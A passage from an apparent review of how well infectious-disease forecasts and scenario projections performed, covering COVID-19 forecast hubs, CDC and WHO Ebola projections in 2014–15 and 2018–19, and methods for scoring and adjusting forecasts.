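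Nearly all the teams were overconfident. Only one set of forecasts had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of outcomes at every scale, and in some sets they contained as few as 23%. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes. Coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% in the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week forecasts for states had coverage below 50%. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021, and in the last set, case counts in most locations fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

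Lopez and colleagues then used estimates of R to sort the forecast weeks into rising, peak, falling and low phases. Teams generally forecast too few cases in the rising phase and too many in the falling one. Even an ideal forecaster would have shown some of this pattern, because the researchers sorted by the week being forecast. Confident forecasts of an increase were most common for peak weeks, followed by rising weeks, which is a stronger sign of lag. Forecasts of a decline were also frequent in the low phase, when cases had stopped falling.

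The baseline beat most teams in both the rising and the falling phases, even though it can't predict a change in direction. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to its wider intervals, which were also the wide forecast's advantage in the worked example. A user who needed to know where cases were heading would have learned nothing from the baseline.

Reporting problems do not seem to explain the pattern. The results barely changed when the researchers excluded outliers or weeks whose counts officials later revised. The structure of the models is a more likely cause. Only three of the 26 models assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change during the forecast period. Routine surveillance also provides no earlier signal for predicting cases. Forecasts of deaths did better, probably because teams could use reported cases to predict deaths.

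Lag remained a problem even with a short fitting window. Nash and colleagues estimated R from the last ten days of cases in 13 US states and held it constant for four weeks. Their forecasts became less accurate with each week ahead and were worst from March to May 2020 and during the Omicron wave. Daily reporting noise was not the main cause, because scores changed little when they replaced the reported daily counts with smoother ones reconstructed from weekly totals. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that Australia's forecasts also performed worst during the first Omicron wave, when all four teams were contributing.

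### Ebola in Sierra Leone

Western Area's Ebola epidemic lasted 27 weeks. The London group forecast it using a model in which transmission drifted over time, the same kind of model it later entered in the RAPIDD challenge. The estimated R fell almost continuously, from 2.9 in mid-August 2014 to 1.3 in early November and 0.6 in early January. Forecasts that held R constant were therefore likely to be too high, as with the simulated data.

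The group measured this on a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means a forecast puts all its probability above the outcome. The best-calibrated version averaged about 0.12 one week ahead, 0.30 at three weeks and 0.44 at five. A value of 0.44 means outcomes fell, on average, around the 28th percentile of the forecast.

The group also tested 16 ways of projecting from the same fits. They checked whether outcomes fell evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts, as they should if the stated probabilities are right. They took a p-value of at least 0.1 to mean no evidence of poor calibration. The table shows the versions that left out random variation and held transmission constant.

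| Transmission rate used for the forecast | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Average of the last 2 weeks | 0.24 | 0.03 | below 0.01 |
| Average of the last 3 weeks | 0.21 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

Averaging, which was meant to reduce the influence of a poorly estimated final value, added lag, and calibration two weeks ahead got worse. The version the group had published during the epidemic, which included random variation, was poorly calibrated at every horizon. Scoring the forecasts in real time would have revealed this early, since the ranking of the versions hardly changed over time.

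The transmission model compared less well with simple rules at longer horizons. One week ahead, it had a ranked probability score of 31, against 35 for a no-change forecast (lower is better). Three weeks ahead, the scores were 81 and 60. But the no-change forecast was poorly calibrated even one week ahead, because its intervals were far too narrow. Funk and colleagues recommend discarding poorly calibrated models first and then using such scores to choose among the rest. That order makes sense for a planner who needs the probability of running out of beds, but it would have left no acceptable version of their model beyond two weeks.

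The p-values are rough guides because they rest on only 22 three-week forecasts, all from one epidemic. The scored series starts in August 2014, three months before the group began its weekly forecasts, so the early forecasts were presumably reconstructed later.

### Dampening growth as cases rise

Forecasters can scale down forecasts that routinely overshoot peaks. In *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation*, Gibson, Fox and colleagues (2025) multiply each forecast by e^(−θS), where S is the total number of cases or admissions forecast over the horizon. This factor, which they call epimodulation, imitates the loss of susceptible people as an epidemic grows. They re-run earlier forecasts and choose the θ that would have reduced the squared errors most.

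Dampening reduced the average error of three simple statistical models of US COVID-19 hospital admissions by 8% to 13% from October 2020 to September 2023, and by 19% to 23% between 1 January and 1 March 2022, around the Omicron peak. For forecasts one week ahead, the change ranged from a 6% reduction in error to a 2% increase. Four weeks ahead, error fell by 11% to 15% in all three models. For influenza admissions, the overall reductions were 18% to 23%. Dampening also reduced the error of the US hub's ensemble by 5%, and by 10% before and during the main peaks.

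These tests were retrospective, and they favour the method in the periods where its gains look largest. The Omicron period begins with the wave already well under way. For the hub ensemble, the researchers selected the nine weeks before each of four major peaks, but a forecaster in the middle of a wave doesn't know when it will peak.

In the invented wave, the growth forecaster has made no errors by the end of week 3, so the best θ is zero and dampening does nothing. The first overshoot, in week 4, raises the best θ to about 0.0003, which would cut the week 5 error from 70 cases to under 30. In Gibson and colleagues' simulated epidemic, θ also stays at zero until growth in the first wave begins to slow, which is why they say the method may not suit a new disease.

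Over the whole invented wave, the best θ is about 0.00045. Suppose a new variant then causes a second wave that grows 50% a week. Once cases exceed about 600 a week, the dampened forecast predicts a fall. At 1,000 a week it predicts about 760, while the epidemic is heading for 1,500. This false turn happens because dampening depends on the size of the forecast, whether or not growth has slowed. Re-estimating θ would raise the forecasts again, but only after some large misses.

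Dampening therefore works best for a wave that resembles earlier ones in size and in the reasons it slowed. During a rapid rise, when the US case forecasts were already too low, dampening would lower them further. It would also do badly when growth pauses and resumes, as in the uncontrolled outbreak of the RAPIDD challenge.

Forecasters have a better reason to dampen growth when they know why it should slow. In sexual networks where a few people have very many partners, those people tend to be infected early, and transmission then slows. *Forecasting of infectious disease epidemics in sexual networks using attenuated renewal processes* models this by letting R decline along an S-shaped curve. These models consistently outperformed the alternatives in simulated epidemics on such networks and in the 2022 mpox outbreaks in five cities. But the city data covered only first waves, so they offer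 little evidence of how the method would perform if cases resurged.

Another way to anticipate a slowdown is to project the recent trend in transmission. For Bangladesh in 2021, Hossain and Alam compared forecasts that held the transmission rate constant with forecasts that projected it from its previous seven daily values. For raw daily reports, projecting the rate reduced the average error one week ahead from 43% to 31%. This method can also predict a turn that doesn't happen if a short dip in reported cases looks like a trend.

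### Weighting models by recent scores

An ensemble could also respond to a turning point by giving more weight to the models that have recently forecast best. But these weights lag too, because a forecaster can't score a two-week forecast until two weeks have passed.

Suppose a forecaster in the invented wave uses whichever method had the smaller error in the latest week. The baseline was better in weeks 5 and 6, so the forecaster uses it for weeks 6 and 7. This helps in week 6, but the growth forecast is better again in week 7. Over weeks 4 to 9, this rule has an average error of 38.5 cases, compared with 39.5 for the growth forecast alone and 36.4 for a plain average of the two forecasts.

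Real forecasts gave a similar result. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) used the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub's weekly forecasts of cases and deaths in Germany, Poland, the Czech Republic, the United Kingdom and France, made on 52 dates from March 2021 to March 2022. Each week they picked the 3, 5, 8 or 10 models with the best scores over the past four weeks, using only forecasts whose outcomes were already known. They then combined these models, either equally or with more weight on those with better scores.

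Averaged across countries, the selected ensembles mostly scored within a few percent of the median of all the models. They did better in some countries and worse in others, but the researchers think this may be due to chance. For deaths, selecting models more often made the forecasts worse. Adding models improved forecasts more reliably, and most of the gain came by the fourth model. With few exceptions, ensembles of four or more models beat the baseline.

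Karami, Redondo Anton and colleagues (2026) tested faster weighting rules on ten models and three US waves in *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting*. The rules raise a model's weight when it does well but still give the others some chance of selection. Combining two kinds of fitting window with different horizons gave 12 settings. The best adaptive method had an average WIS 4% lower than equal weighting and 8% lower than the no-change forecast, but it beat each of them in only six of the 12 settings.

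Much of that gain came from wider intervals. The best method's 95% intervals were about 76% wider than those from equal weighting and contained 91% of outcomes, compared with 76%. Its typical point error was slightly larger. When the models had only the last ten days to fit, a flat forecast at a smoothed recent level had the lowest WIS in five of the six settings. The adaptive rules did best with longer windows, where they scored best in three of six settings. They weighted each model by how well it reproduced the counts in the window, which does not directly show how well it will forecast.

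Weighting should help most when a change lasts much longer than the scoring delay and at least one model follows it. If every model is late, new weights cannot correct the shared error. Weighting can also make the ensemble forecast a false change in trend. When offices close for a holiday, two weeks of low reports make flat or falling forecasts score best, and the ensemble shifts towards them just before the backlog arrives. Scoring only on complete counts reduces that risk but lengthens the delay.

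The US hub's most accurate entry did use recent performance. Its team combined three machine-learning models and set the weights by hand each week. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether the weights, the models or the data explained the entry's success. The hub's own weighted ensemble did no better than the plain median.

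Scores for case counts can look good even when a forecast predicts a turn that doesn't happen, as the percentage errors did in the uncontrolled RAPIDD outbreak. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) therefore scored the direction of the trend separately from the number of hospital admissions in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*. Forecasters who add dampening or adaptive weights can check both scores, because either method could lower the average error while predicting more peaks that never occur.

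## How Ebola projections were revised in 2014–15 and 2018–19

In September 2014, CDC published Ebola estimates for Liberia and Sierra Leone that ran almost five months ahead, while most scored forecasts look only a few weeks ahead. The highest estimate was 1.4 million cases by 20 January 2015. When the epidemic ended in June 2016, the reported total for those two countries and Guinea was 28,616 cases, according to *Spatial model of Ebola outbreaks contained by behavior change*.

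### CDC's estimates of September 2014

*Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, by Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, describes EbolaResponse, the spreadsheet model behind these figures. The model follows people day by day through about six days of incubation and six days in which they can infect others. The number they infect depends on where they are.

| Where patients are | People each infects per day | Share of patients, August 2014 | Share in a control scenario, December 2014 |
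|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment unit or hospital | 0.02 | 10% | 25% |
| Home or community, with precautions and safe burial | 0.03 | 8% | 45% |
| Home, without effective isolation | 0.3 | 82% | 30% |

Multiplying these rates by six days and averaging over patients gives an R of about 1.5 in August and 0.65 in the control scenario. Cases would start falling once slightly under half of patients were in the two safer settings. At CDC's target of 70%, the epidemic would shrink almost as fast as it had grown.

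The researchers fitted the model to cumulative reported cases up to 28 August in Sierra Leone and 29 August in Liberia. They adjusted the shares of patients, the infection rates and the number of imported cases until the curve matched the counts by eye. Other combinations of shares and rates would have matched about as well. They published no probability interval.

The researchers also estimated how many cases the reports were missing. Their model predicted how many hospital beds Ebola patients would occupy on 28 August, and experts estimated that the real number was 2.5 times as high. The researchers therefore multiplied reported cases by 2.5, which assumes that missing cases explain the whole gap. If patients stayed in hospital twice as long as the model assumed, the factor would have been 1.25.

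Reported cases in the two countries were doubling about every 20 days. If nothing changed, the model projected 8,000 reported cases by 30 September and 550,000 by 20 January. Multiplying by the correction factor for underreporting raised these to 21,000 and 1.4 million. The two January figures are reported cases and estimated total cases, not the ends of a range. CIDRAP had to clarify this in *WHO, CDC sketch varying Ebola projections* (2014) after publishing it.

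The two countries had reported 2,914 cases by 31 August. To reach 550,000 in 142 days, the total would have had to double every 19 days. If it had doubled every 25 days, it would have reached about 150,000.

Meltzer and colleagues checked the model against counts that arrived after they fitted it. Its projection was 9% too high for Liberia after 11 days and 7% too low for Sierra Leone after 16. Accuracy over such a short period is weak evidence that the January projections were accurate. A forecaster who assumes a 19-day doubling time when the true one is 25 days will project about 10% too many cases after 11 days and about 3.5 times the true number after 142.

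CDC's estimates assumed no additional interventions and no change in people's behaviour, and Meltzer and colleagues wrote that the higher figures would become "very unlikely" as control measures expanded. They also suggested that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, though their own January figure exceeded that limit. On the day CDC released the estimates, its director, Thomas Frieden, warned that the data were a month old and that the worst case was unlikely to happen, according to Avian Flu Diary's *MMWR* (2014).

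### The update of January 2015

The Liberian estimate soon proved wrong. The October figures below come from Washington and Meltzer's *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (2015), and the December figures come from CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015).

| Country and date | Projected cumulative cases | Reported | Projected ÷ reported |
|---|---|---|---|
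| Liberia, 9 September | 2,618 | 2,407 | 1.1 |
| Liberia, 31 October | 23,000 | 6,525 | 3.5 |
| Liberia, 27 December | 226,000 | 8,012 | 28 |
| Sierra Leone, 13 September | 1,505 | 1,620 | 0.9 |
| Sierra Leone, 27 December | 7,600 | 9,409 | 0.8 |

Liberia accounted for 97% of the cases projected for the two countries by late December, so the huge overestimate came from the Liberian projection. Weekly cases there had peaked at about 600 in mid-September and fallen to 100–150.

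CDC published its update on 8 January 2015, with a new forecast origin of 27 December.

| | September 2014 | January 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Liberia, Sierra Leone | Liberia, Sierra Leone, Guinea |
| Infection rates in the three settings | Fitted | Unchanged |
| Shares of patients in the three settings | Fitted | Re-fitted |
| Imported cases | Added to improve the fit | Not needed |
| Correction for under-reporting | 2.5, from hospital beds | 1.5 for Liberia, 2.0 for the others, from officials' judgement |
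| Last date projected | 20 January 2015 | 20 March 2015 |
| Range | None | Lower and upper bounds |

The baseline again assumed no further change in interventions or behaviour. For the lower bound, CDC assumed that 10% of patients without effective isolation would move into safer settings every 30 days, and for the upper bound it assumed that 10% would move the other way. CDC based the 10% on Lofa County in Liberia, where average daily cases had fallen by 20%, from 15 to 12, within about a week in October. It halved that figure to be cautious. The bounds therefore show the effect of an assumed change, and CDC gave no probability that the outcome would lie between them.

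| Projection for 20 March 2015 | Cumulative reported cases, baseline (bounds) | Corrected for under-reporting | Reported cases that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 8,400 (8,400–8,500) | 12,700 | 8 (4–14) |
| Sierra Leone | 15,700 (13,500–20,100) | 31,300 | 470 (140–1,600) |
| Guinea | 5,500 (4,600–7,200) | 11,000 | 380 (190–790) |

The update was far closer than the original, but it was still too high. Its baselines add up to 29,600 reported cases, more than the epidemic's final total 15 months later, and its lower bounds add up to 26,500. WHO's count for the three countries was 25,178 on 1 April, 12 days after the target date, according to Akst's *Study*, a news article in The Scientist. At least one country must therefore have had fewer reported cases than its lower bound.

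The baseline projection was 18% too high for total cases but nearly 90% too high for new cases. The three countries had already reported 20,116 cases by 27 December, so the projection implied about 9,500 new ones, and at most about 5,100 occurred.

Scoring the January baseline as a forecast is fair because CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) called it "our best estimate". According to the same page, the numbers had fallen because the September figures showed what could happen if nobody acted. Since then, responders had opened treatment units, distributed home-care kits and taught communities how to avoid infection, and people had changed their behaviour.

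That explanation is plausible, but the re-fit could not test it. CDC kept the infection rates fixed, so whatever had slowed the epidemic, the model could reproduce the slowdown only by putting more patients in settings with isolation and safe burial.

Washington and Meltzer used the same model to estimate that treatment units alone prevented 2,244 cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. The projected total for 31 October was about 16,500 higher than the reported total. Community care, changes in behaviour or an inflated projection would have to account for the rest of the difference.

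### WHO's shorter projection

The WHO Ebola Response Team published its own projection in *Ebola Virus Disease in West Africa* (2014) on 23 September, the day CDC released its report. The team estimated R from cases reported between 28 July and 7 September, held it constant and projected confirmed and probable cases to 2 November. The later counts in this table also include suspected cases.

| Country | R | Doubling time | Projected for 2 November | Later count |
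|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guinea | 1.81 | 15.7 days | 5,740 | 2,695 on 27 December |
| Liberia | 1.51 | 23.6 days | 9,890 | 6,525 on 31 October |
| Sierra Leone | 1.38 | 30.2 days | 5,000 | Roughly 5,500 in early November |

(The figure for Sierra Leone is calculated back from CDC's December total, assuming the roughly 500 cases a week that CDC gives for the period.) WHO's projection for Guinea was more than twice the count eight weeks after the target date. Its projection for Liberia was at least 50% too high, while CDC's was 250% too high at about the same time. The WHO team had two more weeks of data than CDC, and its doubling time for Liberia was longer than CDC's 15 to 20 days.

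The WHO projection also stopped after seven weeks. *Ebola cases to explode without drastic action* (Larson and Dosso, 2014) reports that Christopher Dye, WHO's head of strategy and a co-author of the projection, told reporters that extending it to 2 January would give "hundreds of thousands" of cases. Extrapolating from the team's doubling times gives about 165,000 cases by that date, more than half of them in Guinea, where the actual total was still under 3,000. Dye, too, made the warning conditional. Imperial College London's *Swift action needed to curb Ebola outbreak, study warns* quotes him saying that there would be thousands of cases a week unless control measures improved quickly.

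### Why most forecasts overshot

*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, the 2015 review, covered 66 studies. Fifteen gave numerical forecasts of cumulative cases, and 18 of the 22 models that assumed no additional control measures were too high. The reviewers then estimated how the average percentage error varied with features of the forecasts:

- Error fell by 14% for each week later in the epidemic that researchers made the forecast.
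- It rose by 29% for each extra week of horizon. If that compounds, an eight-week forecast has about six times the error of a one-week forecast.
- It was 90% lower in models that restrained growth, for example with a decay term or with contacts that varied from place to place.
- The country and the number of parameters made no statistically significant difference.

The 90% figure applies less widely than it appears to, partly because the epidemic slowed down, as the controlled RAPIDD outbreaks did, and this favoured models that assumed a slowdown. The review also includes only published work, and the median delay between a forecasting study's latest data and its online publication was 50 days.

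*Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) explains why growth looked exponential for so long. National case totals rose exponentially for the first five or six generations of infection. But the generalised growth fits showed slower growth in most districts, where cases levelled off after a few generations. More than 70% of infections can come from family or extended family, so an outbreak soon runs short of new people to infect.

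Local outbreaks of this kind can add up to exponential growth. If each affected district reports a steady ten cases a week and the number of affected districts doubles every three weeks, national weekly cases also double every three weeks, although no district's cases are growing. That growth has to stop once no unaffected districts remain. According to the WHO team, 43 of the 67 districts in the three countries had already reported cases by 14 September 2014, so the number of affected districts could not double again. Spread within large cities could still have kept the totals rising.

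Forecasters could not easily have seen this in time because WHO's district-level data became public only in November 2014, after the main surge. Chowell and colleagues conclude that early projections reaching more than a few weeks ahead are best treated as evaluations of scenarios.

### Error or warning

Aaron King, who led the study on the dangers of fitting models to cumulative counts, told The Scientist that the predictions failed "not only because of the successful intervention" but also because the methods were "inappropriate". Critics also say that such large errors reduce public trust in modellers, but neither review measured trust.

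Defenders of the large projections reply that they showed what could happen without further action and helped to prompt that action. CDC's *Questions and Answers* from September 2014 called the estimates "a warning and a call to action" and said that CDC could not guarantee their accuracy. Chowell and colleagues criticise the exponential models but think that the dire early estimates probably triggered the strong international response.

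A projection that may have changed behaviour is generally hard to score, but in this case the dates help. The United Nations set up its Ebola emergency mission on 18 September, five days before the two projections came out. Meltzer and colleagues also mention commitments that the US government and international organisations had recently announced. Publication cannot have prompted those decisions, although officials may have seen earlier estimates or drafts. Dated memos and budget records could show whether they did, and whether the figures changed how much anyone was willing to spend.

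The publication of CDC's scenario cannot have caused Liberia's turning point. Weekly cases peaked in mid-September, before most people had heard of the scenario, and those patients had caught the virus even earlier. The scenario assumed that people would not change their behaviour, but they already had, and those changes probably slowed the epidemic.

Sierra Leone provides one test of whether the model correctly projected an epidemic without expanded control measures. Control measures expanded there too, so if the model was right, the real count should have been lower than projected, but it was 24% higher. Unless the response made matters worse, the Sierra Leone projection was too low even for an epidemic without that response.

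Projecting Liberia's cases to 27 December with WHO's doubling time gives about 50,000, less than a quarter of CDC's 226,000. Both figures assume no change in control measures, so the response does not explain any of the difference. Part of it arises because WHO left out suspected cases.

The most direct test would be to rerun CDC's August model with the actual monthly shares of patients in treatment units, in community care and at home, taken from admission and burial records instead of case counts. If the model then reproduced Liberia's 8,012 cases, its only error was the assumption that nothing would change. If it still gave tens of thousands, the growth in the model was wrong. CDC's re-fit did not test this, because it inferred the shares from the same case counts it was meant to explain.

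Evidence from the districts suggests the model was faulty. Guéckédou, where the epidemic probably began, already showed slower-than-exponential growth by April 2014, before any large-scale intervention. People there may have become more careful, a change that CDC's projection also assumed would not happen. But if people nearly always become more careful, a projection that assumes they won't is of little use to planners trying to anticipate an epidemic's course. The critics have the stronger case on accuracy, but it remains unclear whether the figures influenced governments.

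### Eastern Congo, 2018–19

On 1 August 2018, WHO announced an Ebola outbreak in North Kivu, a province in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It was the first in an armed conflict zone. Worden, Wannier and colleagues (2018), in *Real-time projections of epidemic transmission and estimation of vaccination impact*, began making projections on 20 August, when there were 102 reported cases. They used four techniques:

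- **Simulation.** Each case infects a random number of others, and R declines exponentially from its starting value. The starting values and rates of decline came from 14 earlier outbreaks. The researchers used rejection to choose which simulated outbreaks to keep.
- **Auto-regression.** This predicts new cases from the numbers in the previous two and four weeks and the ratio between them.
- **Theil–Sen regression.** This fits a line that resists outliers and predicts an outbreak's final size from its size at a given stage, using past outbreaks.
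- **Gott's rule.** This assumes nothing about how far the outbreak has progressed. If the share of cases seen so far is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, there is an even chance that the final total will be more than double the current one.

The simulation and the auto-regression gave forecasts one to eight weeks ahead. The simulation, the Theil–Sen regression and Gott's rule gave estimates of the outbreak's final size. The later figures below come from *Projections of epidemic transmission and estimation of vaccination impact* (Worden, Wannier and colleagues, 2019).

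| Median final size (95% interval) | Origin 13 October 2018, 211 cases | Origin 25 February 2019, 875 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 274 (210–632) | 990 (860–1,295) |
| Theil–Sen regression | 277 (216–485) | 953 (882–1,136) |
| Gott's rule | 421 (222–4,219) | 1,749 (921–17,498) |

By the second forecast, in February 2019, the case count had already passed the upper limits that the simulation and the regression had given in October 2018. *Real-time predictions of the 2018–2019 Ebola virus disease outbreak* reports 2,136 cases by 16 June 2019, above both February limits. Each revision projected a final count a little above the latest one.

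Only the intervals from Gott's rule still contained the total in June, a modest achievement given how wide they were. They should have been even wider, because the published limits match the 5th and 95th percentiles of the rule's distribution, which makes them 90% rather than 95% intervals. A 95% interval in February would have run from about 900 to 35,000. The rule's median was too low both times, as it always is when an outbreak goes on to more than double.

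Worden and colleagues saved the counts as they stood on each date and scored the short-term forecasts against what followed. The score was the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecast had given to the true count. A count given a 1% chance scores −4.6, and one given a 0.01% chance scores −9.2, so forecasts that are confident and wrong score very low. Scores were generally worse at longer horizons. The simulation scored especially badly just before early October, when cases accelerated as the outbreak moved into the conflict zone, and recovered once its data included the acceleration. Its forecasts were narrower than the auto-regression's and scored better when they were right, but its failures were more extreme and its performance was less consistent.

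The researchers judged the short-term forecasts relatively accurate in January and February 2019. On 25 February, the simulation projected 80 new cases over the next four weeks and the auto-regression projected 23. Over the following 16 weeks, cases averaged about 80 a week.

There had been signs since October that the model fit poorly. The researchers widened the tolerance for matching the reported counts from 4 cases in August to 17 by mid-October, 41 on 1 November and 150 by late February, because too few simulations could follow the real counts. Even with a tolerance of 17, they kept only 320 of 34.7 million simulations. The model assumed that transmission declined steadily, so it could not easily match an outbreak that sped up in its third month. Widening the tolerance let the researchers keep using the method without changing that assumption.

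That assumption came from the choice of past outbreaks. The researchers left out the first outbreak in each country, because a country with no experience of Ebola responds differently. This excluded the West African epidemic, and the largest of the 14 remaining outbreaks had about 320 cases. The Congo simulation therefore included the same restraint on growth that had improved forecasts in West Africa, but in Congo it made the projections too low.

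Worden and colleagues also used their simulations to estimate how many people vaccination was reaching. They ran simulations in which the programme reached 0%, 44% or 62% of the people it needed to protect, and counted how many of each matched the outbreak. None of the simulations they kept in February used 62%, which they took as a sign that vaccination was reaching fewer people than planned. But the vaccination level, like isolation in CDC's re-fit, was one of the few things in the model that could change to fit faster transmission than expected. When the article went to press in June 2019, they added a note that the outbreak had outgrown their projections. They concluded that the simulation had probably made transmission fade too quickly and that their vaccination estimates might be too low as a result.

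*Real-time predictions of the 2018–2019 Ebola virus disease outbreak* used a Hawkes process and did not assume a decline based on earlier outbreaks. Its median projections from 16 June were 2,317 total cases after three weeks and 2,544 after nine. The errors were 4.85 and 6.73 cases per day of the forecast period, or about 100 and 420 cases in total. The nine-week projection must have been too low, because a total 420 cases below it would have been less than the count on the day of the forecast. The model projected 408 new cases over the nine weeks, and about twice as many occurred.

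## Judging scenario projections after the event

The CDC defended its 2014 Ebola estimates by saying that they showed what could happen if nobody acted. Such estimates are hard to test because people nearly always respond to an outbreak. All scenario projections have this problem, including good ones, and researchers rarely score them.

### Two errors in one gap

Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, give two reasons why a projection and an outcome may differ. The scenario's assumptions may not have come true (scenario deviation), and the model may be wrong about what follows from those assumptions (model miscalibration). Someone choosing between policies mostly needs to know about miscalibration.

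Suppose modellers project a season's hospital admissions under two scenarios, one in which 50% of older people get vaccinated and one in which 70% do. In the end 60% do, and hospitals admit 8,500 people.

| | 50% vaccinated | 70% vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Projected admissions | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Admissions that would have followed (nobody can observe these) | 12,000 | 5,500 |
| Actual admissions, with 60% vaccinated | 8,500 | 8,500 |
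| Visible gap | +1,500 | −2,500 |
| Part due to the model | −2,000 | +500 |
| Part due to the scenario | +3,500 | −3,000 |

The 50% projection looks 1,500 too high, although the model was 2,000 too low for the conditions the scenario described. It also looks better than the 70% projection, even though the model error for 70% was only a quarter as large. With slightly different numbers, the two errors would cancel and a bad model would appear exactly right. Howerton and Lessler therefore add the absolute sizes of the two errors, which gives 5,500 for the 50% scenario and 3,500 for the 70% scenario. But the sum depends on the unobservable row, which researchers can only estimate.

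### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, scored nearly two years of the hub's projections. Many of these researchers had run the hub or supplied its models, so they were evaluating their own work, though they reported numerous failures.

Between February 2021 and November 2022 the hub completed 16 rounds and released 14. Round 8 was for practice, and the Omicron variant made Round 10 obsolete before it could be released. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the states and the whole country, 12 to 52 weeks ahead. In every round after the first, the organisers chose two factors, such as vaccine uptake and how easily a new variant spread, set two levels for each, and asked for projections of all four combinations.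 According to *Characterising information gains and losses when collecting multiple epidemic model outputs*, a European hub later adopted these methods for 32 countries.

The hub pooled the teams' results by averaging their probabilities, a method called the linear opinion pool. If one model's range for weekly admissions is 100 to 200 and another's is 400 to 500, averaging the ends of the ranges gives 250 to 350, which is unlikely under both models. Averaging the probabilities keeps both possibilities, so the pooled range runs from about 100 to 500. From Round 4 the hub also dropped the highest and lowest probabilities at each value, which narrowed the range somewhat.

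To measure scenario plausibility separately from calibration, the researchers first compared the scenarios' assumptions, not their projections, with what happened. They had data to check 19 of 28 pairs of assumptions, and in 14 of those the true value lay between the two. In the rounds that specified vaccine uptake over time, true coverage lay between the two assumptions in 55% of weeks, ranging from 12% in Round 4 to 100% in Rounds 2, 9 and 14. They found no suitable data on distancing measures, or on how well later variants evaded immunity.

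They then scored the projections only where the assumptions were close to reality. They discarded every week after an unforeseen variant came to cause more than half of US infections, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. In the remaining weeks they scored the scenario whose assumptions were closest to the truth, or two scenarios if they could not tell from the data which was closer.

New variants overtook 7 of the 14 released rounds, a mean of 22 weeks (median 16) into the projection period. Delta alone overtook Rounds 2 to 5. The scenarios were about five weeks old when the hub released the projections. From Round 13, the hub always included a hypothetical variant that evades immunity, and the researchers counted those rounds as valid throughout. Including the variant was sensible planning, but it also made the rounds harder to invalidate, because nobody had data to check the assumption.

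The table shows how the pooled projections did. The last two rows give their relative weighted interval score (below 1 favours the hub).

| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95% intervals, pooled | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals, median single model | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Score relative to a no-change forecast | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Score relative to four-week forecasts | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

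The pooled projections were overconfident, but far less so than the single models. Comparing them with four-week forecasts is unfair to both. For a week five months after a round began, the forecasters had four more months of data. But the forecasters had to commit to one forecast, while the researchers chose which of the hub's scenarios to compare after seeing which assumptions had held.

Plausible assumptions did not guarantee a good projection. In Rounds 6 and 7, the assumptions about how easily Delta spread were about right, yet the hub missed the timing and size of the Delta wave and got its worst scores. The researchers attribute this to several factors, including vaccine protection that faded unexpectedly fast and people taking fewer precautions during a lull in early summer. The hub did best in Rounds 11 and 12, which covered the first Omicron wave, when it had early data on the variant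 from South Africa.

Some projections also did well for the wrong reasons. If the models had been well calibrated, the most plausible scenarios should have scored best when the weeks after a new variant emerged were excluded. They did so in 24 of 42 comparisons. The pooled median got the direction of the trend right (rising, flat or falling) 43% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and it correctly predicted only 24% of the increases.

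Howerton and Lessler have since argued against scoring only the plausible scenarios. They simulated outbreaks in 50 places, with scenarios of 30% and 50% vaccination and true coverage somewhere between. Because the outbreaks were simulated, they could calculate what would have happened at exactly 30% and 50%. Scoring the closer scenario against the outcome gave a biased estimate of the model's error, and the bias grew with the gap between assumed and true coverage. Some of what looks like model error in the hub's scores therefore comes from differences between the scenarios and what happened, and the direction of this bias is unknown.

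### Sweden's scenarios

Sweden's Public Health Agency published scenario curves without probabilities, so nobody could calculate a weighted interval score for them. Darabi, Galanis and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at the agency, devised another measure in *Comparison between simulated scenarios and Swedish COVID-19 cases throughout the pandemic*. They compared each of 27 scenarios from the 11 rounds that gave daily cases with the seven-day average of reported cases.

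Their similarity error runs from 0, a perfect match, to 1. It is a weighted average of percentage errors, each capped at 100%, in these features:

- the date of the peak, with no penalty if it is within 14 days and a heavier weight if it is late
- the total number of cases
- the average rate of growth up to the peak
- the average rate of decline after it

To decide which scores counted as a match, the researchers picked six curves that looked similar to the real one, then chose the weights and cut-off that best reproduced their own judgement. Nine of the 27 scenarios met the cut-off of 0.54.

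The measure's weight on total cases grows with the size of the numbers, and it made up more than three-quarters of the total weight in every comparison. One Round 10 scenario peaked at least four weeks late and had the largest growth error the measure allows, yet it counted as similar because its total was only 20% off. A Round 12 scenario also counted as similar, although its total was 65% off.

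All three scenarios in Round 4 had large errors, of 0.90 or 0.91. The agency had published them shortly after the Alpha variant's period of dominance, and Delta then became dominant. The agency changed its assumptions and issued Round 5 within a month instead of the usual two months. One of the new scenarios had an error of 0.31. Darabi and colleagues say that when transmission was fairly stable, scenarios were more likely to match what happened, but planners need scenarios least at those times.

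### What counts as the record

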